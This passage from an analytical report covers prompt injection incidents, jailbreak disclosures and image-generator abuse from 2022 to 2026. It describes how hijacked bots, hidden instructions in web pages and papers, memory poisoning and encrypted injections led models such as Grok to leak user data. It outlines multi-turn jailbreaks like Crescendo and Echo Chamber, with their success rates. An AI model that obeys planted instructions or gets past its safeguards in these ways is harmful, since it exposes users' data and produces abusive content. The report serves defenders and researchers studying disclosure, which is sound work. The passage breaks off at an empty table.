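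On 15 September, three days after Goodside's post, Twitter users hijacked a bot belonging to remoteli.io, a recruitment startup. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Users got it to disclose its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president, among other things. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as *Incident 352*. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the trick required no programming and was easy to copy. Most of this was ridicule rather than malicious use, and the bot could do little damage because it could only tweet.

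OpenAI had known about the problem for 132 days when Goodside posted. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the flaw was still there because it had no quick fix. The startup that ran the bot had three days, but it had much simpler options, such as having a person approve the bot's replies or switching it off. Companies that built products on GPT-3 could have limited what those products did, but the private report had gone only to OpenAI, and they had no chance to learn of it until September.

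### Instructions in text that other people read

The people who hijacked the bot addressed it directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, when developers were starting to connect models to search engines, email and other programs.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, and instructions on the page influenced it even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also described how attackers might use the technique to steal personal data, direct users to fraudulent sites, distort summaries, or spread an injection from one mailbox to the next like a computer worm. They published their demonstrations and prompts, so anyone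 who wanted to try the attack had working examples.

Early imitators were mostly testing the technique or seeking small advantages. In March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Bing's model produce false information. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that job applicants began hiding instructions in their résumés to deceive automated screening, but does not date the first case.

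The earliest clearly fraudulent use with a firm date seems to be one reported in December 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. A web page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 injection attempts, all intended to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported attempt of its kind and knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working. The report came 34 months after Greshake and colleagues published. Malicious use may have begun much earlier, since an injection in a private email or document would leave no trace on the public web.

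### Counting injections on the open web

Three investigations published in March and April 2026 give the first broad picture of injections on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the only full count. Google looked for changes over time, and Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring. Two of the three investigations used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

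| Investigation | Where it looked | How it found injections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl from October 2025, plus two search engines for internet-connected machines | A search for 3,963 phrases, then review by hand, partly in groups | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |
| Google | Several monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each | A search for known phrases, then sorting by Google's Gemini model and human review | Malicious injections up 32 percent from November 2025 to February 2026, with no totals |
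| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | The company's own detections | 12 cases and 22 techniques, plus percentages with no totals |

In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million pages. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites), because some operators put the same text on hundreds of pages. In about 80 percent of cases, the injection came from the site's operator rather than from a visitor or advertiser.

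Stealing data was among the rarest aims. Of the 15,387 injections, only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. In 8,894 cases the aim was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce gibberish. It was to prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material in 4,093, to expose automated visitors in 3,096, and to promote a product, a source or a person in 1,521. Some injections had more than one aim. The main targets were programs that collect web content for AI companies. Prompt injection was therefore in mass use by October 2025, in the sense that many unconnected people were using it, but a large share of them were trying to keep AI systems away from their own sites.

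Google found a similar mixture of pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI systems. The few injections aimed at data theft looked like experiments, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The 32 percent increase Google reported is hard to interpret without totals, because it could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

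Unit 42's results look more alarming. In its data, 14.2 percent of injections were intended to destroy data and 9.5 percent to get past content moderation. Others were meant to make an assistant send $5,000 to the attacker or buy running shoes. Khodayari and colleagues put only about 1 percent of their cases in the nearest category, harmful computer commands. A security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 also graded severity by the intended action, so an instruction to an AI system to delete its database counted as critical even if no system had ever obeyed it. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limitation, and its ten examples from live sites, which include attempts at fraud and the theft of access keys, cannot show how common such injections are.

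Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive to find out how long the injections had been there. Of 8,620 pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 5,672 already contained an injection, so the practice was well established by October 2024, 20 months after indirect injection became public. The researchers concluded that injections are highly durable, but their sample included only pages that still contained one in October 2025, so it missed any that had disappeared before then. When they revisited pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements were gone, although some of those sites may have shown different content to an automated browser.

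Searches of this kind find attackers who use familiar phrases. They miss unusual wording, encoded text, many injections in languages other than English, and pages that show the injection only to AI systems. A competent thief would have reason to use any of these methods, so the count of 13 is weak evidence about the most dangerous attackers.

The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found rarely worked. The researchers tested 100 different injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 attempts, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for closed commercial models and 4.2 percent for small open models. It reached 8 percent when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six cases the model identified the injection but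 followed it anyway. These tests involved only summaries, so they do not show how often an assistant with access to email or payments would carry out a harmful action.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers, and to assistants with memory

Some uses of prompt injection spread much faster. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal publication. The instructions told any AI system reviewing the paper to judge it favourably. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers by 7 July, one more than Nikkei had. In ten papers the instructions asked only for a positive review, in three they asked for a recommendation to accept, and in two they asked for both. In the other three they outlined the whole review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses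 to mention.

Collu and colleagues noted in *Publish to Perish* (2025) that the idea had already circulated on social media. The firmest date for its publication is December 2024, when Ye and colleagues posted a study of the risks of using language models in peer review. According to Lin, the study showed that injected text could raise a paper's average score from 5.34 to 7.99. Some authors also seem to have copied its wording. Lin quotes the study's advice to present weaknesses as "minor and easily fixable", and nearly the same words appear in the three longest hidden prompts.

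The papers' identifiers give the month of submission and the version, so some of the prompts can be dated. Eleven of the 18 were in the first version of a paper, two from January 2025 and nine from May or June. The other seven were in later versions, whose dates the identifiers do not give. At least two authors were therefore using the method within about two months of the December study. Their prompts were public for about half a year before Nikkei reported them, although a web search for a few stock phrases would have found them.

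Lin regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could include a prompt in the copy they sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin was unconvinced, because a trap could use any harmless instruction, but all of these prompts favoured the author.

The prompts probably achieved little. When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, a hidden prompt made no difference. When Collu and colleagues tested one of the prompts, the model listed negatives despite an instruction not to. It also gave the paper a high rating, but it did the same without the prompt.

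Most injections affect only the conversation in which a model reads them, but an assistant that keeps notes between conversations may carry an instruction into later ones. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, when some ChatGPT add-ons could already save a conversation along with any documents retrieved during it. Microsoft has since reported that companies use "summarize with AI" links to plant instructions in the memory of a visitor's assistant. Clicking the link opens the assistant, so the company doesn't have to wait for an assistant to come across its page. If the instruction favours the company's products, it may influence a recommendation the visitor asks for weeks later.

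The motive is the same as for ordinary search-engine manipulation, and it also appears in the web counts. Khodayari and colleagues found 540 pages on a single host with instructions for AI systems to treat those pages as the authoritative source on their subject and distrust all others. Google found one promotional injection that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

### A data-theft flaw still open after 77 days

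Data thieves have better methods than the ones in the web counts, and developers do not always respond quickly when researchers report them. On 3 June 2026 the security vendor Adversa AI reported a flaw in xAI's assistant, Grok. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how an attacker can put encrypted instructions on a web page, which Grok decrypts and follows when a user asks it to summarise the page. In Adversa AI's demonstration, Grok sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. The user saw no warning and had clicked nothing. A classifier that only reads text cannot recognise the instructions, because they are unreadable until Grok decrypts them.

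xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no answer. On 19 August, 77 days after the report, the attack still worked. Adversa published its findings the next day and withheld the working text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at the time of publication. Adversa has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells a product that it says stops such attacks on coding assistants. Its account covers only its own demonstrations, so nobody outside xAI can say whether criminals had found the flaw as well.

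xAI had been warned before the report. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes how Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to extract user data from Grok in 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison, Rehberger said he had reported his findings to xAI, which asked many questions over several weeks and then closed every issue as "Informational".

Adversa had also used encrypted text to get forbidden answers from Google's Gemini. It did not report this to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, yet the attack's success rate fell sharply between June and August. Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its models or both. By contrast, the developer that did receive a report had not fixed its flaw.

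### Why data thieves held back

The attack was easy to copy from the first week, but malicious use took much longer to appear because there was little to attack in 2022. As Preamble pointed out, models then had no connection to outside systems, so a successful injection produced only strange text. In 2023, Bing Chat and similar products began reading web pages, but most assistants still could not do much on a user's behalf. Google gives a similar explanation for the low quality of the attacks it found. It says that injection had seemed exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised system often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions reliably.

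A thief needs an assistant that reads text from strangers, has access to something valuable, can send it out or spend it, and obeys the planted instructions. Suppose *n* assistants read a planted page, each obeys with probability *q*, and each success is worth *g* to the attacker. The attack is profitable only if *n* × *q* × *g* exceeds the cost of setting it up. Khodayari and colleagues measured a *q* of 0.6 percent for closed commercial models. At that rate, the attacker would need about 170 readings for each success, and many of those assistants would have nothing to steal. A more skilful injection would be obeyed more often, as the Grok demonstration suggests, but would take more work to develop.

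The trade-off is different for the author of a scientific paper. Adding a line of white text takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of a better review makes it worthwhile. Some reviewers were also already using chatbots. Lin cites an estimate that AI systems had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. The reviewer's chatbot didn't need access to email or money, because the author only wanted a better review. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend it doesn't need that access either. These uses of prompt injection spread once people were relying on AI systems for judgments that somebody had a reason to influence.

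The delay may also appear longer than it was because earlier attacks went unobserved. The systematic counts go back only to late 2025 and cover public pages. Developers' records of what their assistants read may eventually reveal earlier attacks, as Symantec's old records did for software flaws.

### What a warning in 2023 could have changed

Greshake and colleagues gave about as good a public warning as anyone could have asked for. They named the products at risk and showed working attacks 34 months before the first dated fraud attempt. If the required response was a complete repair of the model, 34 months was not enough, and nobody yet knows how long the response time *R* would be. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

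Developers can add partial protections in a finite time. Unit 42's list includes training models on known attacks and marking outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. These measures probably contribute to the low success rates in the 2026 tests, but the injections were also crude, and the tests cannot show how much each factor mattered. A product's maker can also limit the damage when the model is fooled. Adversa recommends that the part of a system that reads untrusted pages have no passwords and no power to act, and that the system ask the user before contacting an unfamiliar address. A rule of that kind would have interrupted the Grok attack however well the attacker had disguised the instructions.

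Designers could have adopted such rules in 2023, when most assistants had few powers to restrict. The obstacle was more likely commercial than technical, since each restriction makes an assistant slower or less useful. Greshake and colleagues complained at the time that companies were connecting models to other software without adequate safeguards. More than three years later, in the same week as the Grok disclosure, other researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica.

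Journals and conferences got a usable warning later, from the December 2024 study, but they could have responded quickly. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a paper's file with the text a program can read from an image of the page. Any passage that appears only in the file is hidden from human readers and should be examined. This comparison does not depend on the wording of the injection, so authors could not evade it by rephrasing.

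A threat feed of known injections would have been less useful to the maker of an assistant. About half of the 31,206 matches from the phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues were harmless material such as tutorials and news articles. Only 13 of the confirmed injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to steal data. For a defender mainly worried about theft, responding to an alert about every confirmed injection would be worthwhile only if preventing one theft justified more than about 1,200 responses, assuming all 13 attempts would otherwise have succeeded.

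## Jailbreaks that security researchers published in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, professional researchers announced several jailbreaks the way they announce software flaws, with a name, a list of affected products and usually a statement that they had told the developers. In the six cases below, they announced the technique before anyone was known to have misused it. Early warning is most likely to work in such cases, because defenders can learn of a technique before criminals do.

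Microsoft announced the Crescendo and Skeleton Key jailbreaks. David Kuszmar found Time Bandit and Inception and reported them through the CERT Coordination Center. Two security vendors also announced jailbreaks: HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry, and NeuralTrust announced Echo Chamber.

| Jailbreak | Found | Who was told first, and when | Published | Fixed | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
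| Crescendo | Not known | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, about three months before publication | 2 April 2024 | Microsoft's products, date not known; others not known | Not known |
| Skeleton Key | No later than May 2024 | Other affected developers, date not known | June 2024 | Microsoft's products by publication; others not known | Not known |
| Time Bandit | November 2024 | OpenAI, through CERT/CC on 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | By 30 January 2025, according to CERT/CC | Not known |
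| Inception | No later than 6 March 2025 | Seven developers, between 6 March and 8 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | Some services by 29 April 2025, according to CERT/CC | Not known |
| Policy Puppetry | Not known | Not known | 24 April 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| Echo Chamber | Not known | Google and OpenAI, no later than 24 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | Not known | Not known |

The last column is weak evidence that the techniques did no harm. Most of the discoverers wrote when their techniques were published or soon after, and none except Microsoft had access to the developers' conversation records, where misuse would show.

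### Crescendo and Skeleton Key

In a Crescendo attack, the user starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, building on the model's own answers. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and automate it with Crescendomation, a program that uses one language model to write the messages to another. Crescendomation's average success rate over 50 forbidden requests was 56.2 percent on GPT-4 and 82.6 percent on Google's Gemini Pro. None of the four other methods they tested exceeded 43 percent on either model.

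Such conversations are hard to filter because no single message looks dangerous. Russinovich and Salem (2025) showed this in *Crescendo* with a mild example, leading a model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model complied 99.9 percent of the time after the full series of questions, but only 17.3 percent of the time when they left out the innocuous opening question. A classifier that checks one message at a time would have no reason to block that question.

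Russinovich and colleagues, all from Microsoft, sent the five companies examples and a copy of the program, then waited three months. No company complained or asked for a delay, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters. The paper was first posted on 2 April 2024, so if the three months ended that day, the companies had known since about the beginning of January.

Microsoft adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation. This significantly reduced Crescendo's success even without improvements to the existing detectors, although the company published no figures. Microsoft also added a separate detection model trained on examples of attacks. A developer that can see entire conversations can therefore add some protection fairly quickly.

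But Crescendo kept working. In July 2025 Russinovich and Salem still knew of no defence against multi-message jailbreaks apart from filters on the model's answers. Later that year Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, tested Crescendo on seven newer models from OpenAI and Google, using 12 forbidden requests. It succeeded in 28.6 percent of attempts (about 24 of 84). DAN succeeded in 9.5 percent and failed every time on OpenAI's models. Most of the team worked for NeuralTrust and were presenting a competing technique, so they had no reason to exaggerate Crescendo's strength. Crescendo's success rate was well below those of 2024, but the models were different and the sample was small.

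Skeleton Key gets a model to add a warning to forbidden answers instead of refusing. The user can then ask for anything directly. According to Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, it worked on seven models from six developers in tests during April and May 2024. It worked on GPT-4 only if the attacker could put the text in the system message, the instructions that an application's maker normally writes.

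Microsoft told the other affected developers about Skeleton Key before it published the details in June, as Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) confirms. It had also briefly mentioned the technique, under the name Master Key, in a conference talk. By publication, the company had updated Copilot and its other AI products. One of the seven vulnerable models, Meta's Llama 3, was open-weight, so Meta could not update the copies people had already downloaded.

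### Time Bandit and Inception

Time Bandit confuses ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. According to SC Media, Kuszmar found it in November 2024 and tried and failed to reach OpenAI directly. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. CERT/CC then notified OpenAI on 16 December, between 16 and 45 days after the discovery, and published its note 45 days after notifying the company.

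When CERT/CC tried the technique, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. OpenAI evidently had a filter that could recognise at least some of these prompts. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but does not give a date or describe the change. If the measure worked, OpenAI took at most 45 days to respond after the official report.

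Inception is a jailbreak that places one fictional scenario inside another. Almost the same wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) also covers an unnamed jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle, that worked on seven of the eight. CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025, 50 days after notifying OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 38 days after notifying Meta and 17 days after notifying X about Grok. Microsoft's Copilot was also affected, but CERT/CC gave no notification date for Microsoft.

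CERT/CC wrote that various companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it recorded a statement only from DeepSeek and listed the other six companies as having sent none. DeepSeek considered the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. Outsiders cannot tell from this which services changed or how well the changes worked.

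### Policy Puppetry and Echo Chamber

HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry on 24 April 2025, the same day Forbes published *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025). The technique makes a model treat a prompt as a policy it must follow. *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025) lists vulnerable models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others.

CERT/CC published its note on Inception the next day and listed many of the same companies' products. It described the two jailbreaks in the note as "of low severity on their own", whereas Sestito's subtitle was *Why AI Systems Everywhere Are at Risk*. The techniques differ, so both assessments could be fair, but HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems and had a commercial reason to stress the danger.

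NeuralTrust published *Echo Chamber* (2025) on 23 June. Like Crescendo, the attack uses the model's own answers against it, but it plants suggestive hints early in the conversation. NeuralTrust found it while testing its own security platform. On 24 June, Abdullahi (2025) reported in *AI Security Turning Point* that the company had informed Google and OpenAI and had added protections to its own systems. TechRepublic amended the article in January 2026 to credit Nick Gamb of MindGardenAI with originally reporting the attack. NeuralTrust may therefore have been the second to find it, and the date of discovery is uncertain.

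NeuralTrust tested Echo Chamber with 200 attempts on each of several models. SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* led with the highest success rate, above 90 percent for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography. The rate was above 40 percent for illegal activities. Alobaid and colleagues later tested the attack on the 12 requests, which concerned violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation, and it succeeded 45.0 percent of the time. This is compatible with NeuralTrust's results, but a customer who remembered only the 90 percent figure would have thought the attack about twice as reliable for serious crimes as it was. The later tests show that the attack still worked months after Google and OpenAI had heard of it.

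### A Reddit jailbreak that still worked after seven months

In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and many of the leading models they tested were still vulnerable to it. They then developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tried and got answers to almost any question.

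They reported it to several large developers through official channels, including bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Some companies never replied. Others said their programmes did not cover jailbreaks and suggested a different channel. Kuszmar had a similar experience with OpenAI. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023) describes a jailbreak based on invented personalities, which worked on models deployed from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI and Google were notified of this jailbreak in December 2023 and DeepSeek in June 2025, but none of them acknowledged the report either.

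Fire and colleagues did not name the models they tested or give success rates, so we cannot tell how much of the universal jailbreak's effectiveness came from the Reddit post and how much from their improvements. A company that did not reply to their report may also have acted on it. Still, the finding is consistent with the 2023 measurements by Shen and colleagues, in which some prompts still worked after more than 240 days online. Two years later, developers were still slow to block at least some public jailbreaks.

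### Models broken on the day of release

NeuralTrust broke OpenAI's GPT-5 within 24 hours of its release on 7 August 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Prompts behind the day one GPT 5 jailbreak* (2025). The researchers combined Echo Chamber with storytelling to obtain instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) and other outlets reported four days after the release. NeuralTrust also broke xAI's Grok 4. Alobaid and colleagues recorded success on all three requests they tried by hand, but did not record how soon after the model's release they succeeded.

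An announcement like this shows that somebody with practice obtained at least one forbidden answer, but not how often the attack works. In the manual tests on Grok 4 and four other models, Alobaid and colleagues allowed up to four attempts per request and usually edited and resubmitted a message when the model refused. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. An attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in four attempts about 59 percent of the time. Crescendo showed the same gap on GPT-4, with an average success rate of 56.2 percent but at least one success on 98 percent of the requests.

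Researchers demonstrated Crescendo, Skeleton Key and Echo Chamber by getting models to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, a convenient test because models normally refuse. But the weapon is simple and well known, so obtaining the recipe does not show that a model would give useful help with something more difficult. It also does not show that any criminal will use the technique.

Quick jailbreak announcements are also of little use for comparing the safety of models. Russinovich and colleagues observed that every new model had several published jailbreaks soon after its release, and advised anyone building on a model to assume that someone will eventually jailbreak it. A better comparison would use the number of hours equally skilled testers needed to jailbreak each model, or the success rate of a fixed set of attacks.

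The GPT-5 demonstration is more informative about OpenAI's response to a known attack. NeuralTrust had published Echo Chamber 45 days before GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI already knew of it. GPT-5's protections did not stop a version of the attack, although it may have succeeded because of the storytelling.

*Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. In the entry's AI-written explanation, the relevant event is the production of harmful instructions. Anyone who uses such a database to date the first malicious use of a jailbreak has to separate researchers' tests from actual misuse.

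### The argument over publishing

The case against publication is strongest when researchers do not tell the developer first. Microsoft made this case for ordinary software in *A shared responsibility* (2026), after several zero-day flaws became public without warning to the company. It argued that advance notice lets it update its services before criminals get working attack code.

This argument only partly applies to jailbreaks, because developers can rarely repair them completely. Crescendo still worked on new OpenAI and Google models more than a year after both companies had received the program that automates it. Six months of private notice instead of three would probably not have changed this. A delay gives developers time for partial measures, such as Microsoft's filter for whole conversations, but they cannot expect to finish the repair before it ends.

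Russinovich and colleagues published because most defences dealt with single messages and overlooked simpler methods that users could easily exploit. They also wanted developers to test future models with their program. Publication also reaches defenders whom nobody notifies privately. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model would not have been among the five that received the report on Crescendo. Cisco's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* (2024) included Crescendo in its edition for April, the month of publication. Zebor (2025) covered Policy Puppetry about as quickly for readers of the network company F5 in *Policy Puppetry, Jumping the Line, and Camels*, a review of the week's news.

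There is less evidence that publication makes developers act. Time Bandit is the strongest example, because Kuszmar's own efforts failed and OpenAI had taken some measure by the day CERT/CC published. But an official body had intervened by then, which may have mattered more than the prospect of publicity. The Reddit method still worked on many models after seven months in public, and Echo Chamber worked on GPT-5 despite earlier publicity.

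Opponents of publication also lack evidence, because none of the six techniques has a known malicious use. This favours publishing only slightly, because someone misusing Crescendo sends messages that look ordinary, and even the developer could miss the misuse. SC Media also cited the threat intelligence company KELA's finding that discussion of jailbreaks on the dark web rose by 52 percent between 2024 and 2025. Criminals were evidently interested, but the figure does not show that they were discussing researchers' techniques or that the discussions caused harm. Hughes and colleagues found that accounts of criminals learning to hack from jailbroken models were overstated.

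The harm from publishing also depends on whether misusers would have found the technique anyway. They probably would have found attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. Alobaid and colleagues compared Echo Chamber with seven earlier multi-message attacks, including Crescendo, and MindGardenAI had apparently reported Echo Chamber before NeuralTrust did. Such a technique may therefore stay secret for much less time than the software flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied. People looking for jailbreaks can also learn from large public forums. Fire and colleagues counted about 141,000 members in one subreddit devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT.

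Many of those who discovered these jailbreaks profit from the attention. NeuralTrust and HiddenLayer sell security products, and Microsoft recommended several of its own when it announced Skeleton Key. This gives them a reason to publish early, choose a memorable name and lead with the highest success rate. At least some of the jailbreaks do work, since CERT/CC reproduced Time Bandit and NeuralTrust's tests confirmed Microsoft's Crescendo. The incentive is more likely to distort estimates of how dangerous a jailbreak is, which outsiders find harder to check than whether it works.

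Researchers can announce a jailbreak without publishing everything needed to use it. Fire and colleagues described their results but not their method. This puts some pressure on developers and gives little help to misusers, but the maker of a small product cannot test its own system against an undisclosed attack. CERT/CC disclosed more, explaining the general idea in a few sentences, which may be enough for a skilled attacker as well as for a defender.

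Releasing a program that carries out an attack is harder to justify than describing the attack. Microsoft put Crescendomation into PyRIT, its free testing toolkit, and later added Skeleton Key. NeuralTrust released a program for Echo Chamber. As in the break-ins that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, automation may matter more than disclosure, and these programs automate attacks that would otherwise take some skill and patience. They also let smaller developers test their models cheaply. The large developers did not need a public release, because Russinovich and colleagues had already given them the program. Researchers could have offered it to smaller developers on request and published only the description, though honest testers would have faced some delay.

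## Two waves of abusive AI images: Microsoft Designer in 2024 and Grok in 2025–2026

Like chatbots, image generators take text prompts, and users get past their filters in much the same way, by rewording a request. But their misuse is easier to measure. A jailbroken chatbot usually answers in private, while people who make fake sexual images of real women tend to post them, and xAI's Grok published its images directly on the social network X. Outsiders could therefore estimate the amount of misuse, which nobody has managed for DAN or Crescendo.

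### Filter evasion as a game

Microsoft Designer makes pictures from written descriptions. It relied partly on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3, and Microsoft offered a similar tool called Bing Image Creator. From late September 2023, users of the message board 4chan organised threads for making Nazi and other far-right propaganda with the Bing tool. Media Matters found that users on one 4chan board had linked to the tool more than 300 times, although Microsoft and OpenAI had received warnings about the board in early October.

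The sexual images came from a similar 4chan community. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, found a thread with a challenge to get past the filters of DALL-E, Designer and Bing Image Creator and share what worked. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the first explicit AI image of the singer appeared in the thread on 6 January 2024. Such images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X a day after that. Others asked several participants for their prompts, so the thread spread the method as well as the pictures.

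The images went viral on X on Wednesday 24 January. NBC New York reported that they drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours, and BNN Bloomberg reported over 45 million for a single image. These figures measure views, and nobody counted how many people were using Designer this way, so 24 January is only a proxy for the start of mass use.

On 25 January the news site 404 Media traced the images to 4chan and a Telegram group whose members used Designer. Microsoft announced additional protections on 29 January, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Microsoft said only that it was investigating, and OpenAI denied that its tools had produced the images, although the headline of 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* presents the link to Designer as settled.

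### Shane Jones's warning

On 1 December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported what he believed was a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards. The company's security team closed the case the same day because the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, and suggested that he contact OpenAI. He did so on 9 December, heard nothing back, and on 14 December posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he do so, as GeekWire reported.

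Jones sent his first report 54 days before the images went viral. OpenAI had the details 46 days before, and he published his letter 41 days before. It is disputed whether any of this counts as lead time, because Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and found that his technique did not bypass their filters. Jones called the Swift images an example of the type of abuse he had feared, which is a weaker claim than saying that 4chan users used his method, and no public evidence connects his method to the images. He may have been right about the danger even if he was wrong about the particular flaw.

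Although Jones believed the core problem was in DALL-E itself, he also told the Associated Press that people who made images through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results. If he was right about ChatGPT, Microsoft could have reduced the risk without waiting for OpenAI to change the model. Fortune (2024) published his account in March, when he was still urging Microsoft to withdraw its image tool until it was safer.

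The 4chan thread was a clearer warning. It named the products and showed successful results 18 days before the images went viral. Microsoft announced its change four days after a news report, so it could probably have added the same protections before 24 January if it had been watching the thread. It is unclear how much those protections achieved. A Graphika analyst said that the people involved saw each new restriction as another obstacle to defeat.

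### Grok's first episode, and a prediction

With Grok, the warnings were public and came much earlier. On 6 May 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that people were using the chatbot to undress women in photographs they had posted. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed the practice. Newcombe described dozens of users making such requests in an article for Gizmodo. Grok rejected requests for full nudity but would show a woman in underwear or a bikini. Grok began to refuse after the article appeared, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

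In August xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a setting for sexual content. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), dated 14 August, fifteen organisations asked US regulators to investigate the generator. They had found that the setting was not available for real photographs users uploaded. They wrote that removing this limit was a small choice xAI could make at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

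The letter was more specific than most warnings, identifying the company, the safeguard and the consequence 139 days before the surge. It was not exact, since the surge came through Grok's public account on X rather than the sexual setting in Grok Imagine. But the coalition's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) pointed out that in August the image feature had been part of a separate app, which made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

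### Nine days, 4.4 million images

On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

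Not all of these images were sexual. Three investigations examined their content, and each counted something slightly different. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a collection that overlapped only with the start of the surge. Conger and colleagues examined the most images but counted only those of women.

| Investigation | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
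|---|---|---|---|---|
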